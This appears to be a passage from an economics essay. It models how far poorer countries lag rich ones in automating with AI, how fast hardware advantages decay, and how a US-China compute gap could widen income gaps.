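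A growing income gap doesn't prove this is happening. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poor countries that automate their economies a fixed number of years after rich ones. The delay is the halving time of machine costs multiplied by the number of halvings needed to cancel the poor country's cost disadvantage, which is the same as the basic bound. With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, the delay is ten years. Being ten years behind means a 1.2-fold income gap if the leader grows 2% a year and a 5.2-fold gap if it grows 18% a year, although the follower is no further behind in time.

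The hardware moat also depends on catch-up costs. If followers could copy every improvement instantly, x would stay at zero and the hardware gap would grow only if μ exceeded the gap's own rate of decay. It never does in Sytsma's ranges, so instant copying would rule out a moat. Copying that is fast but not instant might also rule one out. Gan's diffusion rate, which is fitted to a scenario rather than measured, closes 10.6% of the gap a month, more than four times Sytsma's fastest rate. At Gan's rate, even Sytsma's flywheel example converges once hardware is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, but this doesn't show whether a moat exists, because a short lag can persist for years without shrinking.

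Easier catch-up also leaves the existing difference in hardware in place. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American lead over China at a few months in research but about nine to one in compute. Suppose two countries have equally good models and AI does nearly all the work, so that nine times the hardware means nine times the income. With Sytsma's stable-gap numbers, the income gap rises to about 15-fold after six or seven years and is still slightly over ninefold after 20. Sytsma would class this as convergence because the gap eventually closes.
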